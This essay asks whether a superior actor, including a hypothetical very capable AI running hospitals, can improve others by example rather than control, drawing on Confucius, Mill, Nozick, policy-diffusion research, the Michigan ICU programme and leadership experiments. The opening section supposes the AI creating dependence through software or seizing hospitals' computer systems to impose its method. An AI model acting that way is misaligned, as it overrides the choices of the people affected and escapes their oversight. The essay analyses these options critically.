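# Can a superior actor improve others by example rather than control?

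## What counts as leading by example, and what counts as control?

An actor leads by example when it does something where others can see it and leaves them free to copy it or not. The usual opposite is control, in which the actor secures the outcome whatever the others would have chosen. The difference matters most for a superior actor, because it can often do either. A superior actor has much more knowledge, skill or power than those it might influence, and may be a state, a firm, a person or an artificial intelligence (AI). A follower is anyone who sees the example, whether or not they copy it.

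Suppose a very capable AI has found a better way to run a country's hospitals, including how to schedule operating theatres, when to send patients home and which steps prevent infections. One hospital is willing to try it. The AI could run the new system there, publish the results and do nothing more. It could also explain the method to any hospital that asks, or campaign for it among doctors and ministers. It could pay each hospital that switches. It could supply the others with cheap scheduling software until none of them could work without it, and then build the new method into the software. Or it could take over their computer systems and impose the method overnight. Patients might get much the same care in every case, but the hospitals' relationship to the AI would be very different.

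People argued over example and intervention long before computers, and they now ask the question of AI because it has begun to outdo experts in some fields. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But AI's lead is uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models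 on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The hospital case therefore assumes an AI much better than people at running hospitals, which no one has yet shown. AI leaders already disagree in public over whether people should ever hand decisions to such a system.

### Five ways to spread a better method

An example is conduct or a result that others can observe and are free to copy or ignore, without reward or penalty from the actor. The willing hospital with its published figures fits this definition. In open teaching, the AI also explains its method by releasing its protocols, costs and failures and answering questions, but it doesn't press anyone to adopt anything. This still counts as leading by example because it makes the method easier to copy without changing what a hospital gains or loses by refusing.

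Persuasion is an attempt to change minds by argument or appeal, open or hidden. Health researchers draw a similar line between showing and urging. *Nursing innovation*, summarising a 2004 review by Greenhalgh and colleagues, separates diffusion, which is passive spread, from dissemination, which takes active efforts to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion more broadly, as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. That definition would include a demonstration staged to win imitators, which would leave little difference between example and persuasion to compare.

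An inducement is a reward offered on condition that the other party changes, such as the payment to hospitals that switch. People disagree about whether inducements are ethical. Grant (2006) observes in *Ethics and Incentives* that incentives look ethical when people think of them as trade but suspect when they think of them as power.

Control means getting an outcome by removing or overriding others' choices, through force, threats, deception or power over what they depend on. The overnight takeover is control, and so is the change to software that the hospitals can no longer do without.

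### Where the lines blur

Even a demonstration involves choices about what to show. The AI might pick a well-funded hospital with young patients and report the measures that improved most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the worry that selecting which true facts to present can manipulate people. It cites evidence that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate. Some defenders of such framing reply that a surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other. The entry responds that a man in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but this hardly excuses him for bumping a rival out of the door. If the AI leaves out the failures so that other hospitals misjudge the method, it is deceiving them, and deception counts as control.

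Accurate statistics can also influence people without their noticing. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, describes a woman who hears that 86% of the population wear seat belts and puts hers on without thinking about it. A running count of hospitals that have switched might have the same effect on a hospital board. Blumenthal-Barby doubts that sorting influences into kinds can settle whether they are acceptable, partly because the kinds overlap (an offer of money gives a person a reason and also excites a desire). The paper proposes asking whether an influence blocks options or makes them burdensome, whether the person knows that someone is trying to influence them and how, and what they would think of it if they knew. The AI's demonstration does well on these questions if a hospital can decline without being made worse off, knows that the AI hopes others will imitate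 it, and does not mind.

Philosophers have paid more attention to the border between inducement and control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces the modern debate to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, which distinguishes threats from offers by comparing them with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. Refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer does not. By this test, a bonus for hospitals that switch is an offer, and a plan to cut the existing budgets of those that refuse is a threat. But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick's own example is a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is the slave's usual day, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat a person.

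A powerful actor can also shape the baseline. David Zimmerman imagines an employer who prevents anyone on an island from building a boat, then offers a destitute person there work at a bare living wage. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive. The encyclopedia entry suggests that the dispute may be partly verbal, because any coercion seems to lie in the blocked escape. On either view, if an AI first makes the hospitals unable to manage without it and then offers them generous terms, those terms are not an ordinary inducement, and judging them requires asking how the dependence arose.

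Control could arise without anyone planning it, even when people adopt an AI's methods by choice. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) distinguishes tools that widen people's options from tools that replace their decisions, and argues that people need skills, information and engagement to exercise authority, as well as a formal right to intervene. A hospital might freely copy the AI's scheduling method, let its own schedulers go, and find a few years later that it still has the right to refuse the next version but no longer has the skills to manage without it.

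Whether a reform counts as control also depends on who is controlling whom. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that an AI system raises the question of coercive power whenever it restricts what people are free to do, as when a personal assistant blocks its owner from buying meat. It identifies the primary coercer as the person or organisation that defined the constraint. If the new hospital software blocks a prescription outside the protocol, the coercer might be the AI's developer, a health ministry or, most commonly, the hospital's own board. A board that freely copies a method usually goes on to require its doctors and nurses to follow it, so a reform that spreads between hospitals by example can still be enforced by control within each one.

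### The four mechanisms of policy diffusion

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's policy choice affects the choices of others. *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) sets out four mechanisms behind it, which *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) also uses.

- **Learning:** a government adopts a policy because its results elsewhere were good. Italy's ban on smoking in bars and restaurants went unexpectedly smoothly, and this helped to convince the Swiss.
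- **Emulation:** a government adopts a policy because it seems proper or prestigious, whatever its results.
- **Competition:** a government adopts a policy for fear of losing trade, investment or standing to those that have it. The standard case is cutting taxes to keep up with a neighbour.
- **Coercion:** a powerful country or international organisation imposes a policy, by force, by threats or by attaching conditions to money.

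Learning fully counts as leading by example. Emulation also counts, because the actor being copied has attached no reward or penalty, although what gets copied may not be any good. Competition is a mixed case. If the AI's hospital draws away its neighbours' patients and surgeons, the neighbours will copy it to survive. They are hardly free to ignore it, even though the AI has done nothing to them beyond running a successful hospital. Simmons and colleagues mention a stronger version, which the political scientist Gruber calls "go-it-alone power", in which large countries' own decisions change the situation so much that smaller ones have little choice but to follow. A superior AI could have that effect without intending it.

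Coercion does not count as example, and Gilardi prefers not to call it diffusion, because it runs from the top down rather than between equals. The category is broad, including International Monetary Fund loans that depend on economic reforms and the reforms that the European Union requires of countries wishing to join. Some of these arrangements look more like inducements, which raises the baseline problem again. How free a conditional loan leaves a government depends on how badly the government needs it and who caused that need.

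Simmons and colleagues also count monopolising information or expertise as a means of coercion, and they concede that coercion is hard to tell apart from emulation when the actor is dominant. This matters for an AI that knows more than anyone else. If only the AI can assess whether its hospital is really doing better, the other hospitals have to take its word for it and cannot learn from the results.

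### What an example needs in order to improve anyone

For an example to improve others, they must see it, understand it, judge it good, have the means to copy it, and choose to adopt it. The last condition distinguishes example from control. A hospital that adopts a good method under orders may improve just as much, but the improvement is then due to the orders.

The other conditions closely resemble ideas in Everett Rogers's research on how innovations spread. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* lists Rogers's five attributes of an innovation as its relative advantage over what came before, its compatibility with the adopter's values and needs, its complexity, whether people can try it on a small scale, and how visible its results are. All five concern how potential adopters perceive the innovation. Those perceptions can be wrong, and Simmons and colleagues point out that even a government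 that weighs foreign evidence rationally may reach a false conclusion. So the method must actually be good, both for the follower and for the place that tried it first.

A programme in Michigan's intensive care units is a real counterpart to the hospital case, with people in the AI's role. A small team of clinicians, backed by Johns Hopkins and the state hospital association, invited the units to adopt a standard set of steps against bloodstream infections from catheters placed in large veins. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* (Aveling, Martin and colleagues, 2017) reports that 103 units, with 85% of the state's intensive care beds, signed up and completed the programme. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero and stayed there over 15 months of follow-up. The original study could not prove that the programme caused the fall,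 but a later randomised trial in other hospitals also found that infection rates fell faster in those using it.

Many people saw this example, but fewer understood it. Early accounts credited a "simple checklist", which *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* calls a myth, because the programme was a complex social effort that depended on its setting. An outsider could quickly copy the checklist, but the regular calls, residential meetings and monthly comparison of infection rates were harder to notice and reproduce. Resources also mattered, since larger hospitals could more easily divert staff and money to the work.

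England then tried to repeat the result between 2009 and 2011, with a government agency in charge. Of the 17 participating units that Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues studied closely in *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), one transformed its practices, five stepped up what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. Infection rates fell to about the Michigan level, but they were falling equally fast in units still waiting to join. Some staff saw the programme as one more order from the centre, and one consultant described it as "dumped on top of us from above".

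The missing sense of choice may not explain all of this. English units already knew the recommended procedures, which had been government policy since 2007, and the English programme held far fewer meetings than Michigan's. Earlier government pressure, which staff strongly disliked, may even have contributed to the fall in infections that was already under way. If so, the English case is weaker evidence against control than it first appears.

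### What "mainly" allows

Michigan also relied on more than example. The organisers used patients' stories and published evidence to persuade. One of the region's largest insurers paid hospitals to take part and to improve. Michigan also used what Aveling and colleagues call "hard tactics": chief executives had to commit staff time in writing, a unit that failed to submit data would have to leave, and nurses could halt a procedure if a doctor skipped a step. But units joined by invitation, and the heaviest sanction a unit faced was losing its place.

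Most real cases are at least as mixed as this one, so the question is whether a superior actor can improve others *mainly* by example, even if some control is involved. A natural test is to imagine removing each influence in turn. If most hospitals would have adopted the method after seeing their neighbours' results, without payment or rules, then example was the main influence. If they would have ignored the results until they were paid, the main influence was the payment.

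The test does not always give a clear answer. Aveling and colleagues found that direction from the top and influence among peers depended on each other. Requiring units to submit data worked largely because it let them compare themselves with other units, and without the requirement there would have been much less to compare. Removing either the requirement or the comparison might have eliminated most of the gain, so it makes little sense to credit each with a percentage of it.

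A more useful question is what the control was for. A law that makes every hospital publish its infection rates is control, but each hospital still decides what to do about a bad comparison. A law that requires hospitals to use the AI's method takes that decision away from them.

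## Who has argued for example over intervention, and who against?

The older argument about example and intervention is mostly about rulers and states. Most people who favoured example accepted force in some cases, but they disagreed about when force may add to an example and who has a right to be left alone.

### Ruling by virtue

Confucius, who taught in China around 500 BC, thought that a good ruler improves people chiefly by being good. In passage 2.1 of the *Analects*, his collected sayings, he compares a ruler who governs by virtue to the pole star, which keeps its place while the other stars turn around it. He explains in 2.3 that people led by regulations and punishments will stay out of trouble but have no sense of shame, while people led by virtue and ritual, meaning the shared rules of proper conduct, will feel shame and correct themselves. In 12.19 Ji Kangzi, the most powerful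 minister in the state of Lu, asks whether he should kill bad people for the benefit of the good. Confucius replies that a man who governs has no need to kill. If he wants goodness, the people will be good, because his virtue is like the wind and theirs is like grass, which bends when the wind blows.

The reasoning behind Analects 2.3 is that punishment works only while people expect to get caught, whereas people who have adopted the ruler's standards behave well even when nobody is looking. But the grass in Confucius's comparison has no choice about bending in the wind, and Ji Kangzi commanded troops and handed out offices. His subjects might have copied him out of admiration or fear, and an observer could not easily have told which.

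Han Fei, a philosopher of the third century BC who wanted government by strict law, made the classic objection to leading by example. He wrote that Confucius was a sage who travelled widely but won only about seventy devoted followers, while the whole state of Lu, including Confucius, obeyed Duke Ai, a mediocre ruler. Han Fei concluded that virtue moves few people and authority moves nearly everyone. His comparison shows that power gets obedience more widely than virtue does, but not that the duke's subjects became any better, which was what Confucius cared about.

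### Two schools of American foreign policy

In 1630 John Winthrop told the group of Puritans he was leading to Massachusetts that they would be "as a City upon a Hill", with the eyes of all people upon them. Signer points out in *A City on a Hill* that Winthrop followed this line, which American politicians have often quoted as a boast, with a warning. If the settlers broke faith with God, they would become a byword throughout the world and give the enemies of religion something to say against it. An actor that sets itself up as a model can discredit its cause by failing in public.

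John Quincy Adams applied this idea to foreign policy in 1821, when he was secretary of state. He said that America "goes not abroad, in search of monsters to destroy", and that it wishes freedom for everyone but fights only for its own, supporting the freedom of others with its voice and example. The Carnegie Council compares this with Theodore Roosevelt's view that the greatness of the United States forces it into relations with other nations, and that it must act as a people with such responsibilities should. If Roosevelt was right, a very powerful actor cannot just set an example, because whatever it does or fails to do will affect others.

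The historian H. W. Brands (1998) named the two schools. Exemplarists hold that America's main obligation to the world is to set an example as a well-functioning democracy. Vindicationists hold that force must sometimes supplement a good example. Both assume that America has something worth copying.

Monten's *The Roots of the Bush Doctrine* (2005) explains why exemplarists also have reason to fear intervention's effects at home. A country that wants to remake others needs a large army and a strong executive to direct it. These concentrate power in the state, which threatens the liberties that made the country attractive. Alexander Hamilton warned in *Federalist* 8 that danger from abroad drives even free nations towards institutions that tend to destroy their rights. Monten's modern example is the George W. Bush administration's claim that the president could detain "enemy combatants" indefinitely.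 Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor rejected the claim, writing that a state of war "is not a blank check for the president". The episode only partly supports the exemplarists, because war led the presidency to claim the power but the courts resisted.

Intervention may also make a country less admired. Signer cites Pew Research Center polls showing that favourable opinion of the United States fell between 2000 and 2005, from 83% to 55% in Britain, from 78% to 41% in Germany and from 75% to 38% in Indonesia. Signer blames the Iraq war and a wider habit of acting alone. The polls are better evidence of lost goodwill than of lost influence, though, because liking a country is different from wanting to copy its institutions.

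Vindicationists reply that waiting for others to copy is inefficient at best and utopian at worst. Monten says they tend to believe that people would choose democracy if nothing stood in their way. On that assumption, removing a dictator imposes nothing on the population. Bush even hoped that Iraq, once freed by force, would become an example that others in the Middle East would freely copy. Events in Iraq counted against this assumption. The administration first planned to cut its troops from about 140,000 to 30,000 within six months of the invasion, and expected a working interim government within 30 to 60 days. Monten traces these plans to the belief that democracy would grow by itself once Saddam Hussein was gone.

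Monten attributes American policy's move from example towards intervention to both growing power and changing ideas. Between 1865 and 1898 the country's coal production rose by 800% and its steel production by 523%, and it then fought Spain and took the Philippines. By 2003 it spent more on defence than the next 25 military powers combined. Monten accepts that power was necessary but argues that only ideas can explain why expansion took the form of spreading democracy. The founders had a dark view of human nature, including that of Americans. The Progressive reformers of the 1890s thought that active government could perfect society at home and abroad, and Bush's neoconservative advisers shared much of their confidence.

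Both of Monten's main cases combine great power with a missionary ideology, so they cannot show what a very strong country that believed in leading by example would do. He is not hopeful, writing that moral suasion and example are "not usually the preferred policy instruments of hegemonic states". If he is right, a rising actor's early preference for example is weak evidence of how it will behave once it can get its way by force.

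Signer's own proposal is an "exemplarism" that combines American military strength with prestige, so that America leads like a football quarterback whose teammates follow him because he plays well. But Signer counts Bill Clinton's intervention in Kosovo among its precedents. A bombing campaign is a form of control, whatever its purpose, so this version is closer to vindicationism than to Adams's view.

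### Freedom that others win for you

John Stuart Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), called a war to force ideas on other people as criminal as a war for territory or revenue. He found it harder to say whether a free country may help another people rise against their rulers. As a general rule he answered no, because outsiders can seldom be sure that even a successful intervention will do the people good.

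In his view, the only real test of whether a people is ready for free institutions is whether enough of its members will face hardship and danger to win them. If they do not value freedom enough to defeat their own rulers, whoever next commands the army and the treasury will take it away or keep the institutions in name only. Through the struggle, people also become attached to what they have made sacrifices for and learn to put their country's interest above their own, which they do not learn when freedom is given to them.

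Mill anticipated the reply that people cannot learn the virtues of free citizens under slavery and so must first be freed. He conceded that this would settle the matter if intervention gave them freedom, but he thought it rarely did. He has a weaker answer to the objection that a people may lose to its government only because the government has more guns, since a small, loyal, well-armed force can hold down a large population that wants to be rid of it. Mill also generalised from a handful of cases, while political scientists have since counted the results of forced regime change.

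Mill allowed several exceptions to non-intervention. A free country threatened by a coalition of despots may ally itself with the popular party in each of their countries. After winning a defensive war, it may refuse to make peace with a ruler who would remain a menace. When a civil war is deadlocked, or one side could win only through extreme severity, neighbours may demand a compromise. Outsiders may also help a people held down by a foreign army, or by a tyrant whom a foreign army supports, because their failure to win does not show that they care too little about liberty. Mill's example was Hungary, whose revolt against Austria was close to success when Russia sent troops to crush it. He thought Britain should have declared that if Russia helped Austria, Britain would help the Hungarians. "Intervention to enforce non-intervention is always rightful," he wrote, though not always prudent.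 In this last case, the intervening power uses force to stop another outsider from deciding the outcome, and leaves the people to settle it themselves.

### The peoples Mill left out

Mill applied all of this only among "civilized" peoples, such as those of Christian Europe. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, an extract from the same essay, he gave two reasons for treating other peoples differently. International rules depend on reciprocity, and he believed that "barbarians" could not be relied on to observe any rules. He also believed that they were still at a stage where foreign conquest and rule were likely to benefit them. He thought that independence, which more advanced peoples need to develop, generally held these peoples back. He asked whether Gaul and Spain would have been better off if they had never belonged to the Roman Empire. He wrote that barbarians have no rights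 as a nation except to treatment that will fit them to become one as soon as possible.

Mill held that the ordinary rules of morality between individuals still applied, and some scholars read him as opposing wars of aggression begun to found an empire. But he reversed his doctrine for peoples he judged immature. He expected them to learn freedom under foreign rule, although he thought Europeans could not learn it from outsiders who fought for them. In the extract, he does not explain why foreign rule would teach freedom better, name a test the subject people could pass to end that rule, or name a judge other than the ruling power.

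Mill was hardly a neutral judge. He had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858. The Cato Institute quotes the opening of the essay, in which Mill describes Britain as a country that desires no benefit to itself at the expense of others. An actor that believes it is wiser than the people it rules, and that it wants nothing from them, has little reason to doubt its right to rule them.

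### Communities that compete for members

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick sorted utopians by how they would pursue their vision of a perfect society. An imperialistic utopian would force everyone into one pattern of community. A missionary utopian hopes to persuade everyone to adopt the pattern but will not force them. An existential utopian wants the pattern to exist somewhere, so that those who like it can live that way, and is the only one of the three who could be content with example alone.

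Nozick proposed a framework in which many communities coexist, each with its own rules. Communities have to attract and keep their members, and may not conscript them. Monks, communists and capitalists could all build what they believed in and try to set "an alluring example". People would leave or change the communities they disliked, and others would copy the ones that flourished.

One of Nozick's arguments is that people differ too much for a single way of life to suit them all. He lists people including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and the baseball manager Casey Stengel, and asks the reader to describe the society that would be best for every one of them. He also argues that even if one society were best for everyone, it is very unlikely that anyone could design it by thought alone. Trying out many communities and discarding the failures, which he called a filter, requires less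 knowledge, because people can recognise that something has gone wrong without being able to describe in advance what would go right. The candidates also get better, since new communities start from the survivors.

A superior actor would weaken the argument about knowledge, because if it understood people far better than they understand themselves, it might design a good society on the first attempt. Nozick replied by asking who could be confident that even a great genius's blueprint would work. People who cannot check the blueprint still have reason to want it tried somewhere first. Superior knowledge also would not make people alike, so the argument from their differences would still hold.

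Nozick expected almost every utopian to accept the framework in the end, since each believes that good and rational people would freely choose his pattern. In a footnote he describes an exception, someone who thinks that one pattern is best for everyone, that corrupt people will never choose it, and that there is no way to get from corrupt people to better ones. It follows that somebody must impose the pattern forever. Mill also justified ruling "barbarians" on the ground that they supposedly could not choose well, but he expected the rule to improve them and so to end.

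### Who can leave, and who enforces the framework?

The framework comes from a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world to live in, and its inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would prefer and believe would last. A stable world could not have an exploiting monarch, because the subjects would all move to a copy of it without the monarch. More generally, a group will admit a newcomer only if its members are at least as well off with that person as without, counting what they give up to attract the newcomer. Any number of groups can compete for each person, so competition raises what each person is offered to their marginal contribution, the value their presence adds for the others.

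In Nozick's thought experiment, people can leave without expense and no one can stop them, so those who stay must prefer to. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, observes that real people may stay because moving is too expensive or because someone stops them. Unless both obstacles are absent, staying doesn't prove that members think their community is the best. This also matters to anyone looking for a model to copy, since a large and steady membership may only mean that leaving is expensive. Bader identifies three arguments in Nozick's discussion of utopia and finds all of them inadequate.

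Leaving also requires somewhere to go. By Nozick's own reasoning, no community will admit a person who takes more than they give, unless its members have agreed to share on some other principle. Someone who is poor and chronically ill may have the right to leave but find no community that will admit them.

Children are worse off. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* considers parents in an isolated community who neglect their children's education. The children grow up knowing of no other way to live, and could not manage elsewhere even if they did. Nozick saw the difficulty and wrote that children must learn what alternatives exist, but he did not say how. Compulsory lessons or inspections would mean overriding some parents.

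The right to leave matters so much because the communities can be strict. Nozick allows them to restrict which books circulate, and a communist settlement may require members to share equally for as long as they stay. He relies on a minimal state to protect people who want to leave and to stop communities from attacking one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes this state as protecting only the rights of life, liberty, property and contract. Nozick took a similar view of morality in a later book, from 2001, where he held that only an "ethics of respect" may be enforced and that people should take up higher ideals by choice.

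Not everyone agrees that the state is the right guardian. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* discusses the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who denies that Nozick's framework and the minimal state are the same thing. A state that can protect people's freedom to leave any community has to be stronger than each of them. It is also under much less pressure than the communities to treat people well enough to keep them, because moving to another country is far harder than moving to another community.

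## Why would anyone follow an example?

Nozick relied on people copying the communities that flourish. But copying usually takes some effort or sacrifice, and self-interested people need a reason to make it. Economists have studied two main reasons. Followers may learn something from an example, such as that a job is worth the effort. Or they may already know what the job is worth, and join in because they do not want to take advantage of someone who has gone first. A superior actor can more easily give people the first reason, since it knows more than they do, but it is less clear that they would feel they owed it anything.

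### Why effort convinces when talk does not

The standard model of the first reason comes from Hermalin's *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998). Hermalin distinguishes leadership from authority because people follow a leader voluntarily, and asks how a leader can get rational people to follow her when she has reasons to mislead them. Zhou's *Essays on Microeconomics* (2012) works through a simple version of the model.

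A team of N people shares its output equally. Output is θ (the Greek letter theta) times the team's total effort, so θ measures how much good an hour's work does. It might be high because a new method works, or low because the method is useless. An effort of e costs the person who makes it e²/2, which means that each extra hour is more tiring than the last. Each member's payoff is therefore

(θ/N) × total effort − e²/2.

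In a team of N, a member who adds one unit of effort raises output by θ but receives only θ/N. For someone already working at level e, the extra effort itself lowers their payoff by about e, so a self-interested member who knows θ stops at θ/N. The team would do best if everyone worked N times as hard, at θ, but nobody has a reason to, a problem economists call free-riding.

Now suppose that only the leader knows θ. She could announce it, but she receives a share of whatever the others produce, so she gains if they work harder. In a team of three where everyone knows that θ is 3, each member works 1 and ends up with 2.5. If the leader could convince the other two that θ was 6, they would work 2 each and she would end up with 4.5. Since she would want to claim a high θ whatever its true value, her followers have no reason to believe her.

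The others can believe the effort a leader makes first and in view, because she bears its cost and earns less from it when θ is low. A leader who wanted to pass off a θ of 3 as 6 would have to work as hard as one who really had 6, which means an effort of 4 in the solution below. The others would then work 2 each. Her share of the output would be 8 and her effort would cost 8, leaving her with nothing, whereas she would keep 2 if she worked honestly. Economists call this a costly signal, an act people can believe because it would not benefit someone who did not mean it.

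### Solving the model

In equilibrium the leader does the best she can given how her followers will react, and her followers draw the right conclusion from what she does. Suppose she works at level kθ, where k is a constant. The number k follows in four steps.

1. Followers who see an effort of e conclude that θ is e/k. Each of them then works e/(kN).
2. The leader foresees this. If she works e, the team's total effort will be e + (N−1)e/(kN), and she receives θ/N for each unit of it.
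3. She raises her effort until one more unit brings her as much as it costs, which happens when (θ/N) × (1 + (N−1)/(kN)) = e.
4. Her followers' conclusion is right only if e = kθ. Putting this into the equation, cancelling θ and multiplying by k gives k² − k/N − (N−1)/N² = 0. The positive solution is k = (1 + √(4N−3))/(2N).

For a team of three, √(4N−3) is 3 and k is 4/6, or two thirds. If θ is 6, the leader works 4. Each follower concludes that θ is 6 and works 2.

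| Team of three, θ = 6 | Leader's effort | Each follower's effort | Output | Leader's payoff | Each follower's payoff | Team's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ and moves together | 2 | 2 | 36 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Only the leader knows θ and she moves first | 4 | 2 | 48 | 8 | 14 | 36 |
| Best possible for the team | 6 | 6 | 108 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

The team gains 6 from having a leader, but she loses 2. The followers work exactly as hard as they would if they had known θ all along, so all of the improvement over the first row comes from the leader's extra effort. They learn θ from her example but don't become more public-spirited, which is much less than Confucius hoped for from a good ruler.

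In any team of two or more, the leader ends up with less than she would if everyone had known θ. Zhou also proves that when members have equal shares, those higher in a hierarchy work harder and earn less than those below them. The leader's burden grows with the size of the team. By the formula, the leader of a team of 100 works about ten times as hard as each follower.

She may still prefer leading to hiding her work from her followers. If they could not see it, they would act on the average θ they expected. Suppose θ is 6 but they expect 3. They would work 1 each, and she would work 2 and end up with 6, which is worse than the 8 she gets by leading. If they expected 6, she would get 10 by working unseen. She does equally well either way if they expect 4.5. So in this model, a leader gains from setting an example only when the others seriously underestimate what she knows to be good.

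An example can also pass from one follower to the next. Zhou considers a chain in which the second person sees the leader, and the third sees only the second. With θ at 6, their efforts are about 4.4, 3.2 and 2, and the team's total payoff rises from 36 to nearly 41. The second person works harder because he now has an example to set. This depends on the third person not seeing the leader, because otherwise he would learn nothing new from the second person's effort. So showing everyone the example at once is not always best. Zhou suggests that a charity could raise more by approaching donors one after another without revealing the whole history of gifts.

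### What the model leaves out

In Hermalin's model everyone's efforts add up, so the leader's work never makes anyone else's less useful. In real life it often does. For example, once somebody has paid for a village well, the neighbours have no reason to pay for a second one. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) points out that when contributions crowd one another out, going first will often lead to smaller contributions. Hal Varian showed in 1994 that a first mover may deliberately give little to leave the cost to the others. A superior actor is more likely to cause the opposite problem, by doing so much that nobody else needs to do anything.

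The model also understates the value of talk, because its leader speaks once and has no reputation to lose. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which leaders could only talk. The leader knew the likely return on a joint venture, could recommend investing, and often stood to gain more from the investment than the followers did. Leaders protected their credibility by holding back recommendations that might have made them money. A leader who expects to need people's trust again can therefore make her word credible, though she gives up some opportunities to do so.

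### Separating knowledge from reciprocity

People might copy a generous leader because they learn something from her generosity, or because they want to return a kindness. In everyday life these reasons are hard to tell apart. Potters and colleagues separated them in an experiment with 192 students at the University of Nottingham, who played 18 rounds in pairs with anonymous, changing partners. In each round a player could take 40 pence or contribute, and a contribution gave each player 0, 30 or 60 pence with equal probability.

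A player interested only in money should always contribute when the return is 60 pence and never when it is 0. The interesting value is 30, because the contributor then gets 30 pence instead of 40, but the pair get 60 in total. The leader always knew the return. In some sessions the follower knew it too, and in some the follower saw the leader's choice before choosing.

When only the leader knows the return, a follower who sees her contribute can conclude that it is 30 or 60. These average 45, which is better than 40, so he should contribute too. The leader can foresee this, so she should contribute even when the return is only 30, since she will receive 30 from her own contribution and 30 from his.

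The students did roughly that. Letting followers see the leader's choice raised total contributions by about 50%, and leaders and followers both earned more. Followers copied 81% of the leaders' contributions and 92% of their refusals. When the return was 30, leaders contributed 75% of the time if the follower could see them and 15% if he could not. They behaved this way from the first round, so they did not need to learn it by trial and error.

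When both players knew the return, seeing the leader's choice made no significant difference to total contributions or to earnings. With the return at 30, some followers reciprocated, matching a leader's contribution a third of the time, but they always copied a refusal. A contribution cost the leader 10 pence, a one-in-three chance of getting 30 back was just enough to cover that, and most leaders did not contribute. Followers contributed 27% of the time when they could not see the leader's choice and 9% when they could.

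The first version succeeded partly at the follower's expense. When the return was 30, a follower who copied the leader's contribution received 60 pence in all, but he would have received 70 by keeping his own 40. He contributed because he could not tell from her choice whether the return was 30 or 60. Copying was worthwhile on average, since followers who matched a contribution earned 91 pence, against 86 for those who did not. But in the rounds with a return of 30, copying helped the pair and left him worse off, and he might have refused if he had known the return.

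Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin (2007) prove a related theoretical result in *Leadership and Information*. Their leader has no special talent, only exclusive access to information, and the group can reach the best possible outcome because she reveals only part of what she knows. An actor that practises open teaching publishes everything, and so gives up this advantage. An actor that withholds information to keep the advantage is getting people to do things they would sometimes refuse if fully informed, which is uncomfortably close to deception.

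### Evidence for reciprocity

Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership by Signaling in Teams*, tested Hermalin's own ideas in another experiment and got the opposite result. A leader could try to convince a follower by working first where the follower could see her, or by giving up part of her payoff. They found that visible effort worked more through reciprocity than through signalling.

Potters and colleagues attribute the difference to design. Meidinger and Villeval's game was more complicated and had several equilibria, all inefficient and with unequal payoffs. Its players also met repeatedly, whereas the Nottingham students kept changing partners. If this explanation is right, the two results are compatible, because people read signals better in simple games and reciprocate more with partners they will meet again. Most working teams resemble Meidinger and Villeval's setting more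 than the Nottingham one.

Field evidence also suggests that both reasons operate. Jack and Recalde (2014), in *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, invited people in 52 rural Bolivian communities to contribute money towards environmental education books for the local school. In some groups the community's elected leader gave first, in public. In others a randomly selected member did, and in the rest everyone gave privately. Average contributions rose when the elected leader went first, but hardly changed when the random member did. Elected leaders gave more when they had to set an example, and followers gave amounts closer to the first gift they saw, so a small first gift made other small gifts more likely.

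Jack and Recalde also told some participants about the quality of the books. Those who were not told responded more to the elected leader's gift, as the signalling model predicts. But those who were told still responded, so the gift did more than show that the books were good. They were probably not afraid of the leader, because they made their own gifts in private.

Status may partly explain why people follow an example. Randomly selected members who resembled the elected leaders in traits such as education and wealth had as much influence as the leaders. But the leaders chose how much to give, so Jack and Recalde could not cleanly separate the effect of a large gift from the effect of the kind of person who makes one.

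### Groups in which the leader knows nothing special

Most experiments on leading by example use a public goods game, in which each player keeps money or pays it into a pot that the experimenters multiply and share equally. In a typical version, four players have 20 tokens each, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. Paying in a token therefore costs the player 0.6 tokens but returns 1.6 to the group. A purely selfish player would pay in nothing, but many real players are conditional cooperators, who pay in if others do.

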